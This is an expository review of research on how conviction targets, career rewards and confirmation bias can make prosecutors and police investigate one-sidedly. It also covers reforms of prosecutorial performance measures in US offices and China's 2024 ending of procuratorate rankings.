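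Nyhan and Rehavi studied whether party politics influences US attorneys, who often need party support for their next post. The Bush administration's attempt to replace nine US attorneys caused a scandal in 2006. One of the nine, David Iglesias of New Mexico, alleged that two Republican members of Congress had pressed him to charge a Democrat before that year's election.

The researchers collected federal prosecutions for state and local corruption filed between 1993 and 2008, and used court records and news coverage to identify defendants linked to a party. They compared cases filed just before an election with cases filed just after it. There is no reason for the strength of the evidence to change on election day, so a sudden shift in which party's members face charges suggests that prosecutors are timing charges around the election.

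They found that prosecutors were more likely to charge members of the opposition party, relative to members of the president's party, shortly before an election than shortly after. Prosecutors also moved faster on opposition cases before elections. Assistant US attorneys who filed relatively more pre-election cases against the opposition were more likely to become US attorneys later, and a similar pattern held for US attorneys who became federal judges. The link with promotion is a correlation, and ambitious people may both time their cases carefully and pursue promotion more energetically.

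Nyhan and Rehavi (2016), in an earlier version of the paper, report no measurable difference in conviction rates between the parties, although hurried cases might be expected to fail more often. In 2009, Sanford Gordon had inferred from the relatively short sentences opposition defendants received that prosecutors brought weaker cases against them. Nyhan and Rehavi instead attribute the gap in sentences to plea bargaining. They found that prosecutors offered members of the president's own party worse deals, perhaps to avoid appearing to favour them. The gap disappeared after a 2005 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Booker*, gave judges more freedom over sentences. If the president's allies had committed worse crimes, judges would presumably have kept giving them longer sentences.

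Their explanation is that a prosecutor needs both a party's goodwill and a good legal reputation. Outsiders would notice a hopeless case or a suspiciously generous plea, and that would damage the prosecutor's reputation, but they can rarely tell whether the prosecutor should have waited another month to file charges. On this theory, career pressure affects whatever outsiders can't easily observe. The search for exculpatory evidence is at least as hard to observe as the timing of charges, so the finding that prosecutors didn't bring visibly weak cases is only limited reassurance about how they investigated.

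### Does a career produce a "conviction psychology"?

Much academic writing on wrongful convictions holds that years of rewards and courtroom contests give prosecutors a "conviction psychology", which makes them more prone to bias as their careers go on. If this theory is right, the longest-serving prosecutors should pose the greatest risk to innocent suspects.

Ronald Wright and Kay Levine tested this idea by interviewing more than 200 state prosecutors in eight offices in the south-eastern and south-western United States between 2010 and 2013. These were ordinary prosecutors, not people selected because they had handled wrongful convictions. *Prosecutor Risk, Maturation, and Wrongful Conviction Practice* (2017) reports that interviewees consistently described the opposite. In their experience, prosecutors usually became more balanced over time, and the greatest risk came from those who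 were new or resisted maturing.

In *The Cure for Young Prosecutors' Syndrome*, Wright and Levine describe what experienced prosecutors regretted about their early years. They had treated every case as important, sought trials constantly and postured with defence lawyers. They credited their change in approach to growing confidence, experience of serious crimes that put small ones in proportion, and life outside work, including parenthood. They had also learned to examine files more sceptically after being let down by witnesses and police errors.

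People's accounts of their own improvement deserve some suspicion. Wright and Levine themselves cite a study of prosecutors in Brooklyn, many of whom believed they were more generous to immigrant defendants than they were. Selection is also a problem, because prosecutors who stay for 20 years may always have been different from those who left after two.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Some of the prosecutors, along with others in a related project, completed a survey of ten invented cases with varying evidence and criminal records. Senior and junior prosecutors chose about the same number and severity of charges, but weak evidence had more influence on the senior prosecutors' plea offers, especially in serious cases. This shows that the senior prosecutors were more realistic about how a trial might go. But an innocent suspect needs someone to investigate why the evidence is weak, and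 a better offer may only make a false guilty plea more tempting.

Wright and Levine also cite two studies that bear more directly on the search for facts. One, which monitored 56 offices over three years, found that prosecutors with more than five years' experience spent 35 per cent more time than their less experienced colleagues deciding whether to accept a case. The less experienced prosecutors then spent nearly twice as long preparing the cases they accepted. For the other, Ellen Yaroshefsky and Bruce Green interviewed 35 prosecutors about disclosure and concluded that experienced lawyers probably hand over evidence earlier and more fully. Senior lawyers are more likely to have suffered a reversal on appeal, a judge's criticism or some other embarrassment for disclosing too little.

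These findings count against the claim that bias steadily deepens with experience. Rewards may still have an effect, since the youngest prosecutors usually have the most to gain from a trial win or a good annual count. Tessman remembers anxiety about the 30-case quota as a problem for younger colleagues, and Boylan and Long attribute the extra trials to lawyers building a career. The pressure the theory describes may therefore be real but strongest early in a career.

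The federal government is now replacing veteran prosecutors with beginners. ProPublica's *They Just Passed the Bar. Now They’re Federal Prosecutors* identified more than 50 new assistant US attorneys with less than three years' legal experience, about 20 of whom had passed the bar within the past year. The lawyers who left the Justice Department in the first 18 months of Trump's second term had averaged more than 13 years in government. Wright and Levine recommend putting junior and senior prosecutors on the same teams so that beginners learn balance sooner, but that requires keeping enough senior prosecutors.

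## How rewards lead to one-sided investigation

Economists have modelled what happens when an employer pays for only part of a job, and psychologists have studied how people investigate when they aren't paid for a result. The models are theoretical and most of the experiments used students or volunteers, so both are indirect evidence about police and prosecutors, but they help explain when a target makes an investigation one-sided.

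### Attention moves to the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, which the tests didn't cover. Earlier models could not represent the opponents' worry because they gave the worker only one task. When a job has several tasks, pay affects how workers divide their time among them as well as how hard they work.

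In a simple version of the model, a worker spends time t₁ on a task that nobody can measure and t₂ on one that the employer can measure. The employer pays a fixed wage plus an amount, a, for each unit of measured work. The worker's cost, C, depends only on the total time:

Worker's gain = fixed wage + (a × t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂)

An hour on either task takes the same effort, but only an hour on the measured task earns the payment a. Any payment, however small, therefore gives the worker a reason to drop the unmeasured task altogether. For a detective, the measured task might be building a case that leads to a charge, and the unmeasured one might be testing whether the case is right.

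Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind a risky income. The result depends on their assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it between the tasks as the employer asks. The employer accepts less total effort so that both tasks get done.

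Some evidence for the theory comes from business. Builders' contracts for home improvements rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily. Electronics firms tended to sell through their own employees rather than independent agents in places where an individual's sales were hard to measure. Both patterns fit the theory, but other explanations are possible, and neither pattern involves a court.

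The model needs two adjustments before it applies to a detective. First, an unchecked case still has some value, because most suspects may be guilty anyway, so the argument for having no reward at all is weaker than in the theorem. Second, the two tasks may not always compete. In the more general version of the model, rewarding one task can increase both if doing it makes the other easier. A detective who knocks on every door in a street to find witnesses against a burglary suspect may meet someone who saw a different man, and a charge target could encourage that kind of work. But once there is enough evidence to charge, phoning the suspect's employer about an alibi does little to meet the target. A charge target should therefore do the most damage to enquiries that mainly test a case that already looks strong enough to charge.

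### Why a further search can only cost the investigator

In the multitask model, the worker neglects checking because it earns no reward. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) identify a stronger disincentive, because a successful check can take away a reward the investigator was about to receive.

Suppose an investigator earns w if a case leads to a charge, and already has enough incriminating evidence for one. Searching further takes time and effort worth K. With probability x, the investigator finds exculpatory evidence that cancels the incriminating evidence, and there is no charge.

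Stop now: w

Search further: (1 − x)w − K

Difference made by searching: −xw − K

With w = 100, x = 0.3 and K = 5, stopping is worth 100 to the investigator and searching is worth 65, so searching means a loss of 35. Only 5 of that loss comes from the work itself. Extra staff or better equipment might reduce the 5 but would leave the other 30. Doubling the reward would increase the loss to 65. On a fixed salary the loss would be 5, which a conscientious investigator might accept.

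An office could pay for exculpatory evidence directly, but the payment would have to replace the lost reward and cover the searches that find nothing. In this example, that means at least 100 + (5 ÷ 0.3), or about 117. A bonus of 20 would only raise the value of the search from −35 to −29.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument that employers tend to base rewards on decisions because decisions are easier to verify than information. An employer who sees only the decision cannot distinguish an investigator who found strong evidence on both sides from one who found nothing, because neither case leads to a charge.

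### Splitting the search between two advocates

Dewatripont and Tirole propose giving each side of the question to a different person. In their model, a decision-maker can move in either of two directions or leave things as they are. Searching for evidence in favour of either direction takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. If both searches succeed, or neither does, the decision-maker leaves things as they are.

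If one person earns w for a change in either direction and nothing otherwise, the expected gains are:

One search: xw − K

Both searches: 2x(1 − x)w − 2K

The second search adds x(1 − 2x)w − K to the investigator's expected payoff, where w is the reward and K is the cost of each search. When x is one half or more, this amount is negative whatever the reward. With x = 0.3 and K = 5, the reward has to reach about 41.7 before one person will agree to do both searches, and the expected payment is 17.5. Two advocates, each paid only when the decision goes their way, will search for a reward of about 23.8 each. Their expected payments add up to 10, exactly the cost of the two searches. The comparison assumes that the single investigator commits to both searches in advance. An investigator who could stop after finding something would usually do so.

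*Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward the information people provide as well as the final decision, and concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts. If the theory is right, a court may learn more from two committed opponents than from one neutral official whose pay depends on the result. That supports funding the defence well. It is harder to reconcile with ABA and United Nations standards, which require the prosecutor to take part in the contest and remain neutral.

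*Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (Hoppe and Kusterer, 2011) found evidence of the underlying incentive problem in a laboratory experiment. Participants played employers and workers in a sales setting where promoting one product could reduce the chance of selling another. When the products competed, participants were significantly less likely to promote both if one worker was responsible for both than if each product had its own worker.

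*Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents* (Kusterer, 2014) reports that the experiment had 474 participants and four conditions, with one or two workers and with or without conflict between the products. When the products conflicted, employers earned slightly more on average from one worker than from two, contrary to the theory's prediction. Some lone workers promoted both products anyway, mostly after a generous wage offer. Goodwill partly made up for the poor incentive, and a sense of professional duty might do the same for a prosecutor, though the experiment didn't test that.

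A split is less effective in real criminal cases than in the model, partly because the two sides seldom have equal resources. *Searching for evidence* (Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach, 2019) models opponents who gain different amounts from winning and can search for evidence on several issues. In an earlier version, a chapter of Kusterer's thesis, the side with less to gain may not search at all. The decision-maker then hears only one side's evidence and has to guess what the other might have found. Limiting the number of issues can lead the weaker side to search again, which improves the decision.

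The thesis mentions white-collar trials in which a rich company faces an understaffed prosecution, but in an ordinary burglary case the defence is more likely to be the weaker side. The defendant has a lot to lose, but a lawyer on a flat fee earns no more for an acquittal than for a quick plea.

In Beniers and colleagues' model, both advocates can search in two successive periods. If one finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, and stops searching unless that result also earns a reward. Beniers and colleagues find that it is cheaper to have the advocates search in turn, because the second one's reward can then depend on what the first has found. Criminal defence works in a similar way, since the lawyer answers a case the police have already built. But searching in turn makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. In a burglary case, for example, the shop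 camera may have recorded over the relevant night before the defence lawyer asks for the footage.

The police are also likely to come across exculpatory evidence while looking for something else. A partisan who finds such evidence has good reason to hide it, as the Durham prosecutor did with the DNA results in the Duke lacrosse case. But Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can conceal or forge evidence. Without effective disclosure rules, splitting the search may leave the most useful exculpatory evidence with the side that has a motive to hide it.

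Working for one side may bias even an honest expert's judgment. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists into thinking they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts used standard tests to score the same offenders' risk of reoffending. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. Two advocates may therefore provide more evidence between them, but each may interpret it less reliably.

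### When a conviction rate rewards the search

In Dewatripont and Tirole's argument, the investigator earns a reward for each successful case, much like a prosecutor judged by the number of convictions. A conviction rate creates a different incentive, because dropping an innocent suspect before charging can raise it.

In this example, an office receives 1,000 suspects, 800 guilty and 200 innocent. Courts convict 90 per cent of the guilty people who are charged. An office that investigates even-handedly clears 150 of the innocent before charging and prosecutes the remaining 850 people. A neglectful office charges all 1,000. The table shows how the comparison between the two offices depends on the chance that a court convicts an innocent defendant.

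| Chance of convicting an innocent person | Even-handed office | Office that charges everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 740 convictions, 87.1% | 800 convictions, 80% |
| 70% | 755 convictions, 88.8% | 860 convictions, 86% |
| 90% | 765 convictions, 90% | 900 convictions, 90% |
| 95% | 767.5 convictions, 90.3% | 910 convictions, 91% |

Counting convictions rewards neglect in every row. In the first row, the neglectful office wins 60 more convictions than the even-handed one, all of innocent people. The even-handed office's conviction rate is about seven points higher in that row, which is the best case for the screening defence of conviction rates. That advantage disappears if courts convict innocent defendants as often as guilty ones, at 90 per cent, and reverses if they convict the innocent more often.

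Courts probably do better than that on average, but the average hides the cases where an innocent person looks guilty. Suppose the 40 per cent in the first row arises because courts would always convict 80 of the 200 innocent people, who look guilty, and always acquit the other 120. An office that cleared all 200 would win 720 of 800 cases, a rate of 90 per cent. An office that cleared only the 120 would win 800 of 880, or 90.9 per cent. The second office's rate is higher because it left the other 80 to be convicted. A conviction rate therefore gives an office no reason to look further when a confident but mistaken witness has identified a suspect, although that suspect most needs further investigation.

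The reward for searching is also small. Nobody knows at the start which suspects are innocent, so the even-handed office has to investigate all 1,000 to gain its seven points, or about 0.007 of a point per suspect. An individual detective would hardly notice it, and an office can get a similar improvement with less work by dropping cases that look weak without finding out why.

Plea bargaining weakens the condition further, because an innocent person's guilty plea counts as a conviction even though no court has tested the evidence. In *The Innocent Defendant's Dilemma* (2013), Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins accused students of cheating on a test and offered them a deal if they admitted it. About 89 per cent of those who had cheated accepted, as did 56 per cent of those who had not. The stakes were far lower than a prison sentence, so these figures are only a rough guide to what defendants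 do.

If suspects in the first row of the table accepted pleas at those rates, and everyone else went to trial with the same odds as before, about 99 per cent of guilty defendants and 74 per cent of innocent ones would be convicted. The even-handed office would have a conviction rate of 97.4 per cent and the neglectful one 93.8 per cent, so the even-handed office's advantage would shrink from about seven points to under four. More generous offers or a larger trial penalty would shrink it further.

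A rate that counts only trials avoids this particular problem but, like the Colorado bonuses, gives prosecutors a reason to settle doubtful cases.

### Investigators who name a suspect early

In all these models, an investigator neglects exculpatory evidence because finding it takes effort or brings no reward. Psychologists have found the same neglect when no reward is at stake. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting that belief.

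In *Prime Suspect* (2009), Barbara O'Brien gave all participants the same mock police file and asked some of them to name a suspect partway through. Naming a suspect early made them more likely than the others to seek evidence against that suspect and to interpret evidence as a sign of guilt.

In a second study, O'Brien asked people who had named a suspect to consider why they might be wrong. That reduced the bias, but asking them to think of other suspects did not. Police supervisors often tell detectives to keep an open mind, and a list of alternative names may look like proof that they have, but asking for the weaknesses in the main theory seems more useful. However, the participants were not experienced detectives, and they had no real victim or senior officer waiting for an arrest.

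In *From Devil's Advocate to Crime Fighter* (2019), Moa Lidén, Minna Gräns and Peter Juslin studied how Swedish prosecutors assess invented cases. The prosecutors were better at questioning a case before they had decided to charge than afterwards. Sweden requires its prosecutors to be objective throughout, and the experiment offered them no bonus for a conviction. The finding matters for systems in which the same lawyer decides whether to charge and handles any evidence that appears later.

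In *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations* (2018), participants planned questions for suspects, and their questions assumed guilt more often when the suspect had been apprehended. Apprehension is a poor reason to stop asking questions that an innocent person could answer usefully, even though it usually indicates something about the evidence.

*Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* (2003), an older American study, tested how such expectations affect questioning. Saul Kassin, Christine Goldstein and Kenneth Savitsky paired 52 interrogators with 52 people who were guilty or innocent of a mock theft, and led some interrogators to expect that most suspects were guilty and others that most were innocent. Those who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it and pressed harder for a confession, particularly when the suspect was innocent. People who later heard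 recordings found the suspects in that group more defensive. An interrogator who expects guilt can therefore make a suspect behave in ways that look like evidence of guilt, and a prosecutor reading the transcript could easily take that behaviour at face value.

These experiments give good evidence that bias can appear without any target, so abolishing conviction and clearance targets would not be enough to make investigations neutral. They don't show how much a target adds to that bias in a real office. The bias and the targets probably reinforce each other, since a detective who is sure of a suspect will underestimate the chance that a further search could clear him.

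An investigator on a fixed salary has no charging reward to lose by finding exculpatory evidence. Using the earlier numbers, if the office pays 20 for such evidence, a search that costs 5 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an expected gain of (0.3 × 20) − 5 = 1. But an investigator who thinks the chance is only 5 per cent will expect to lose 4, and won't search. Even a well-designed reward can therefore fail if the investigator has already decided who did it.

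### Answering for the result or for the reasoning

If removing targets isn't enough, one alternative is to change what investigators have to answer for. Outcome accountability requires people to justify how a decision turned out, while process accountability requires them to explain how they reached it.

In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw studied people who keep investing in a failing choice. Participants divided a marketing budget between two products, learned that their choice had done badly and then allocated more money. Those who expected someone to judge how they made the decision were less inclined to keep backing the failing product. A detective who has spent weeks on one suspect faces a similar temptation to persist, though an experiment on marketing budgets is only weak evidence about murder inquiries.

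In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that process accountability could make people's probability judgements more accurate, while outcome accountability tended to make them less consistent. One explanation is that answering for a result creates stress without showing people what to do differently, whereas answering for a method encourages them to use the available information more carefully.

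But process accountability doesn't always help. In three studies, Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) asked people to make judgements from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each cue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on another. Pieces of criminal evidence often depend on each other in this way. A fingerprint on a kitchen window, for example, is less incriminating if the suspect had repaired the window the week before.

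The largest challenge comes from forecasting. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those held accountable only for accuracy did better than those held accountable only for using the recommended methods. Those held accountable for both were more accurate than the methods-only group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy-only group.

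Forecasters, however, eventually learn whether the event happened, while prosecutors learn whether a court convicted the defendant, which depends partly on their own choices about what to investigate and disclose. The tournament therefore supports judging investigators by whether they were right, but not by convictions, which can be wrong. The case for examining an investigator's process is stronger when the truth can't be reliably checked later.

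It also matters whom investigators and prosecutors answer to. In a review of this research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before they commit themselves, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about their method. A deputy prosecutor who must explain an acquittal to a boss who campaigns on convictions meets none of these conditions. In a related argument, O'Brien warns in *A Recipe for Bias* (2009) that the incentives in prosecutors' offices can aggravate ordinary errors of judgement. An unannounced review of case files by someone with no stake in the result would come closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, if detectives knew from the start that it might happen.

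### What exonerations can show

Laboratory studies cannot show how often one-sided investigation convicts innocent people. Exonerations, in which officials clear someone after a conviction, provide real cases. *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross et al., 2020) examined the first 2,400 cases in the US National Registry of Exonerations and found that official misconduct had contributed to 54 per cent of the convictions. Officials had concealed exculpatory evidence in 44 per cent of the cases. Police officers had committed misconduct in 35 per cent and prosecutors in 30 per cent, with some overlap.

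These cases show that concealment recurs in known wrongful convictions, and individual files can show in detail what a detective knew and when. They provide much less evidence about searches that nobody made, because concealed evidence leaves a document or witness that someone can find later, while an unchecked alibi may leave no trace. The 44 per cent could therefore understate how often investigations were one-sided.

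The percentages also don't measure how much concealment raises the risk of a wrongful conviction. Measuring that would require knowing how often officials hide evidence when the defendant was guilty, or was innocent and went free. The cases aren't representative of all wrongful convictions either, because lawyers and journalists focus mostly on people serving long sentences for murder or rape. In 2015 the registry reported that 261 of its 1,702 exonerated people, about 15 per cent, had pleaded guilty, although guilty pleas account for more than nine in ten felony convictions. People who accept short sentences have less reason to spend years fighting the conviction, and they usually have less help.

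Jon Gould and colleagues dealt with part of the comparison problem in *Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (2013) by comparing 260 wrongful convictions with 200 "near misses", in which an innocent defendant was charged but then acquitted or had the case dismissed. Withheld evidence, forensic errors, a weak defence and a weak prosecution case were among the factors that distinguished the wrongful convictions. The weak prosecution case may be a factor because officials who were already sure of a suspect kept going when the evidence should have made them doubt. False confessions did not distinguish the two groups, even though they often explain why an innocent person was charged.

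The study also found more wrongful convictions, relative to near misses, in more punitive states. Political pressure on prosecutors could explain this, but so could harsher juries or poorer public defence in those states. To isolate the effect of a target, researchers would need to know which offices had one when each case was investigated, and compare them with similar offices that had none.

Some drug cases in Houston, Texas, show how hard it can be to infer a motive from an exoneration. Police arrested people after cheap roadside tests indicated illegal drugs, and many pleaded guilty within days. The county laboratory tested the samples after the convictions and found no illegal drugs in some of them. The results establish that those defendants were innocent of possessing drugs, but not whether prosecutors accepted the early pleas to raise a conviction figure, to clear a crowded court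 list, or because the defendants wanted to go home.

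## Offices that changed what they measure

Reformers have spent more than 20 years trying to replace the conviction rate, mostly in American district attorneys' offices. In 2024 China's highest prosecuting body dropped its own scoring system. These efforts show which figures an office can realistically collect, but very little about investigations, because the reformers rarely examined how anyone searched for evidence.

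### The American Prosecutors Research Institute's framework

*Do Lower Conviction Rates Mean Prosecutors' Offices Are Performing Poorly?* (Nugent-Borakove and Budzilowicz, 2007) came from the American Prosecutors Research Institute, the research arm of a professional body, the National District Attorneys Association. It reports that about 90 per cent of the association's media calls concerned low conviction rates and high rates of plea bargaining. It recommends other measures of performance partly to defend budgets and answer critics, so the institute was trying to help prosecutors as well as hold them to account.

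The institute published its framework as *Prosecution in the 21st Century* (2004). It had three goals: fair, impartial and prompt justice; safer communities; and integrity in the profession and coordination across the justice system. For the first goal, an office might track convictions, dismissals, prison sentences and how long cases took. For the second, it might use crime rates and a survey of residents' fear of crime.

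The third goal is closest to prosecutorial neutrality. Its measures include justified ethics complaints, errors by prosecutors and disciplinary action. These measures only count problems that someone discovers, so an office that hides exculpatory evidence without being caught looks as good as one that discloses everything.

With federal money, the institute tested the framework in two county offices, each serving more than 800,000 people. One was traditional, and the other practised community prosecution, in which prosecutors work with residents on the causes of crime. Nugent-Borakove, Budzilowicz and Rainville (2009) explain in *Exploring the Feasibility and Efficacy of Performance Measures in Prosecution* that they left out the third goal because the data on integrity and coordination were unusable. The offices were also more interested in whether they were "doing justice", although it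 is hard to see how they could judge that without knowing about their own errors.

Staff had to count by hand to get even ordinary figures, because case management software made it hard to extract data. Some measures covered only six months, although the 2007 booklet describes an 18-month collection. Definitions also varied, and one office counted cases with three or more defendants as gang cases even if none of the defendants belonged to a gang.

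The researchers concluded that conviction rates appeared to be valid measures of performance, despite prosecutors' long-standing objections. But the detailed results for the ratio of convictions to cases charged were mixed, and the researchers left that ratio off their list of possible core measures, which included sentence length, case processing time and fear of crime.

"Valid" also had a narrow meaning in this study. The researchers used correlations and factor analysis, which looks for figures that rise and fall together and may reflect the same underlying thing. If police make many arrests one month, convictions and prison sentences may later rise together, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The analysis could show that the figures were related, but not that they measured justice. With so few months of data, many of the expected correlations were not statistically significant.

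Nugent-Borakove and colleagues advised against turning the measures into performance standards, because laws, resources and crime patterns differ so much between offices. They tested the framework, not the offices' performance, so the study can't show whether measuring different things changed anyone's work.

### The Prosecutorial Performance Indicators

In 2017, criminologists at Florida International University and Loyola University Chicago began a more ambitious project with prosecutors in Chicago, Milwaukee, Jacksonville and Tampa. *Prosecutorial Performance Indicators* (Kutateladze, 2018) describes a menu of 55 measures, seven of them on racial and ethnic disparities. The project's implementation guide (Prosecutorial Performance Indicators, 2020) groups the indicators under three goals: capacity and efficiency, community safety and well-being, and fairness and justice. Each goal has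 three objectives, and an office should track at least two indicators for each objective.

The table gives five examples, with the likely source of the data and the easiest way to improve the figure without doing better work.

| Indicator | Who supplies the data | An easy way to look better |
|---|---|---|
| Cases rejected at filing compared with cases dismissed later | The prosecutors' own case records | Reject every doubtful case unread |
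| Acquittals for violent crimes | The same records | Settle any case that might be lost |
| Frequency of contact with victims | Prosecutors and victim advocates | Make more calls, but shorter ones |
| Racial disparities in plea offers | Case records, if staff enter the offers | Make everyone's offers equally harsh |
| Conviction integrity reviews, which re-examine past convictions | The office doing the reviews | Open many reviews and close them quickly |

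Conviction integrity reviews are directly relevant to neutrality because they require someone to look again for evidence that clears a convicted person. But they happen only after the conviction, and an office that counts reviews without counting what they find learns little. The ninth objective, ethics and integrity, is also relevant, but the office holds much of the information that would reveal a breach.

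The comparison of rejections and dismissals, Indicator 2.1, is the most useful for cases still in progress. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 cases, and 300 of each office's cases turn out to be too weak to pursue. One office rejects 100 at filing and dismisses 200 later. The other rejects 250 and dismisses 50, which spares 150 more people from being charged. If the second office examined its files carefully, this is an improvement that a conviction rate based on verdicts would not show.

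But some exculpatory evidence appears only after filing. If a prosecutor then traces an alibi witness and drops the case, the dismissal counts as a weak case the office should have caught earlier. An office could avoid this by recording why it dismissed each case and treating new evidence of innocence as a good reason. According to the guide, however, offices may not record reasons for dismissal. Tampa's prosecutors revised their codes for case outcomes in 2020 with the project's help, and similar codes could help distinguish dismissals that result from a careful search from those that result from poor screening.

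The project's *Reject or Dismiss?* (2022) examined the same choice. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Choice to Reject Cases to Serve Justice* summarises the researchers' recommendations, which include ending automatic filing and requiring prosecutors to justify a decision to file. A written justification is a process measure that takes some effort to fake. But a prosecutor asked only for reasons to charge may become more committed to the case against the suspect. O'Brien's experiments suggest that asking why the case might be wrong would work better.

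The project hasn't abandoned convictions altogether. Kutateladze describes Indicator 4.2 as the conviction rate for violent crimes, while the guide calls it acquittals for violent crimes. The difference matters when a prosecutor drops a filed case after learning that the suspect is innocent. Doing so lowers a conviction rate that includes every filed case, but doesn't add to a count of acquittals.

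The guide warns that "one should not decide how to measure their own success", yet it lets offices drop indicators that don't suit their priorities, alter others and invent their own. Some flexibility is sensible, since a small rural office has different problems from Chicago's, but it also allows a chief prosecutor to avoid an embarrassing figure. The guide also advises managers to set ambitious benchmarks and reward staff when trends improve, which makes the new indicators as subject to Goodhart's law as the old ones.

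Most of the results reported in the guide are changes in how offices keep and publish records. Cook County, which includes Chicago, hired its first chief data officer and put case-level data online in 2018. Jacksonville won a grant and hired a research associate and a data specialist. Outsiders may now see more of what these offices do, but the guide contains no evidence that prosecutors or police became more likely to pursue exculpatory leads.

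### What reform-minded offices do now

An office can publish new indicators and still promote people for the old results. In *How We Judge Prosecutors Has to Change*, Barkow, Lang and colleagues (2019) write that offices have long based promotions, raises and who gets the best cases on figures for indictments, trials and convictions. A prosecutor who finds a problem with the evidence and dismisses the case does worse on these figures despite making the right decision.

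Their proposals include giving staff credit for declining to prosecute arrests that lack sufficient evidence, for contact with crime survivors and for resolving cases without imprisonment. Credit for declining weak cases would remove part of the penalty for finding exculpatory evidence. But if a manager only counts refusals, a prosecutor can earn credit by refusing cases that needed another week of investigation. Someone has to read a sample of the files to check whether the refusals were justified.

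Barkow and colleagues cite the New York police department's CompStat system as a model because it judged precincts by their long-term effect on crime rather than by arrests. The example is awkward because retired New York commanders, surveyed by the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman, described pressure to record crimes as less serious than they were. The new measure gave police less reason to make needless arrests but a reason to misreport crime.

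In November 2026, Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of reform-minded elected prosecutors, published *Setting the Standard*, which describes offices attempting this kind of change. The network's researchers reviewed policies and practices in 29 offices in late 2025 and early 2026. They interviewed the heads of 26 and relied mainly on public material for the other three.

Some offices use data and independent evaluation to assess outcomes, identify disparities and comply better with disclosure rules. Of these uses, disclosure matters most for neutrality, because an audit can compare what police and prosecutors held with what the defence received, although it can't find evidence that nobody collected. The network describes the study as a landscape scan, not a representative survey or an independent evaluation of each practice, so it shows what sympathetic offices are trying but not how common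 these practices are or whether they work.

Other offices, such as San Luis Obispo County's, still present their conviction rates as a reflection of staff integrity. KPRL's *District Attorney Dan Dow Releases Five-Year Data For Traffic Statistics* (2026) reports that the county's prosecutors made this claim while also saying that seeking the truth mattered more than securing a conviction.

### China ends its rankings

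According to the OECD, few countries have adopted indicators that systematically cover prosecutors' performance. China went much further than most. For years its procuratorates, the offices that approve arrests and bring prosecutions, treated acquittals and withdrawn charges as signs of poor work. Under many local scoring schemes, an office or an individual prosecutor could lose points for either, which affected bonuses and promotion.

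Chinese prosecutors often couldn't avoid an acquittal by dropping a doubtful case early, because superiors also restricted decisions not to prosecute. Withdrawing the charge later lost them points. A prosecutor who came to doubt a suspect's guilt therefore had several reasons to continue the prosecution, and judges knew that an acquittal would harm colleagues in another state office. Yu Mou's *The Construction of Guilt in China* (2020), drawing on fieldwork in Chinese prosecutors' offices, describes how performance indicators shaped routine decisions and discouraged challenges to the police account.

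China's Supreme People's Court reported 465 acquittals in public prosecutions in 2023 and about 1.66 million people convicted, or roughly one acquittal for every 3,600 convictions. Scoring alone can't explain why acquittals were so rare, since China's courts, police and prosecutors work closely together and answer to the same party leadership.

In 2020 the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national body, introduced a wider set of case-quality indicators. The main one was the "case-to-item ratio", which compared the number of cases with the number of procedural steps, or items, they generated. A case that prosecutors twice sent back to the police for more investigation counted as one case but at least three items. The ideal ratio was one to one. The procuratorate reported that the average fell from 1.87 items per case in 2019 to 1.43 in 2020.

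There was good reason for the measure, since prosecutors had sometimes returned cases just to gain time while suspects waited in custody. But returning a file because nobody had checked an alibi also raised the ratio, so an office could lower its ratio either by ending pointless delays or by giving up necessary enquiries. The procuratorate encouraged prosecutors to make the enquiries themselves, which they could do if they had the time.

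In October 2024 the procuratorate's leadership announced that it would cancel all "unnecessary, inappropriate and unreasonable" assessment of prosecutors' offices, especially local ones. It would no longer use the national system of indicators, set benchmark values or rank regions by their case data. With this announcement, the leadership acknowledged unusually directly that the figures had become a problem.

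The change ended the national rankings but not all assessment. The leadership said offices would still have to manage their caseloads and check the quality of individual cases, and Chinese law still requires appraisals of individual prosecutors. If a local chief still treats an acquittal as a failure when deciding on promotions, ending the rankings will make little difference to the prosecutor handling the case.

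Most of what is known about the period since then comes from the procuratorate itself, which describes a shift from chasing figures to reviewing cases. No independent study appears to have compared case files from before and after October 2024. Acquittal figures alone wouldn't show whether this shift has happened, because a rise could mean either that prosecutors had stopped pressuring judges and withdrawing doubtful cases or that they were screening cases less carefully.

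### Keeping an office accountable

Simple figures make it easier for outsiders to criticise an office. A voter can remember, for example, that a conviction rate fell from 85 to 70 per cent and ask why. The South African contributor to the Daily Maverick who defended conviction rates would keep them for a similar reason, as long as people read them in context. An office that replaces one percentage with a long list of indicators may become harder to challenge.

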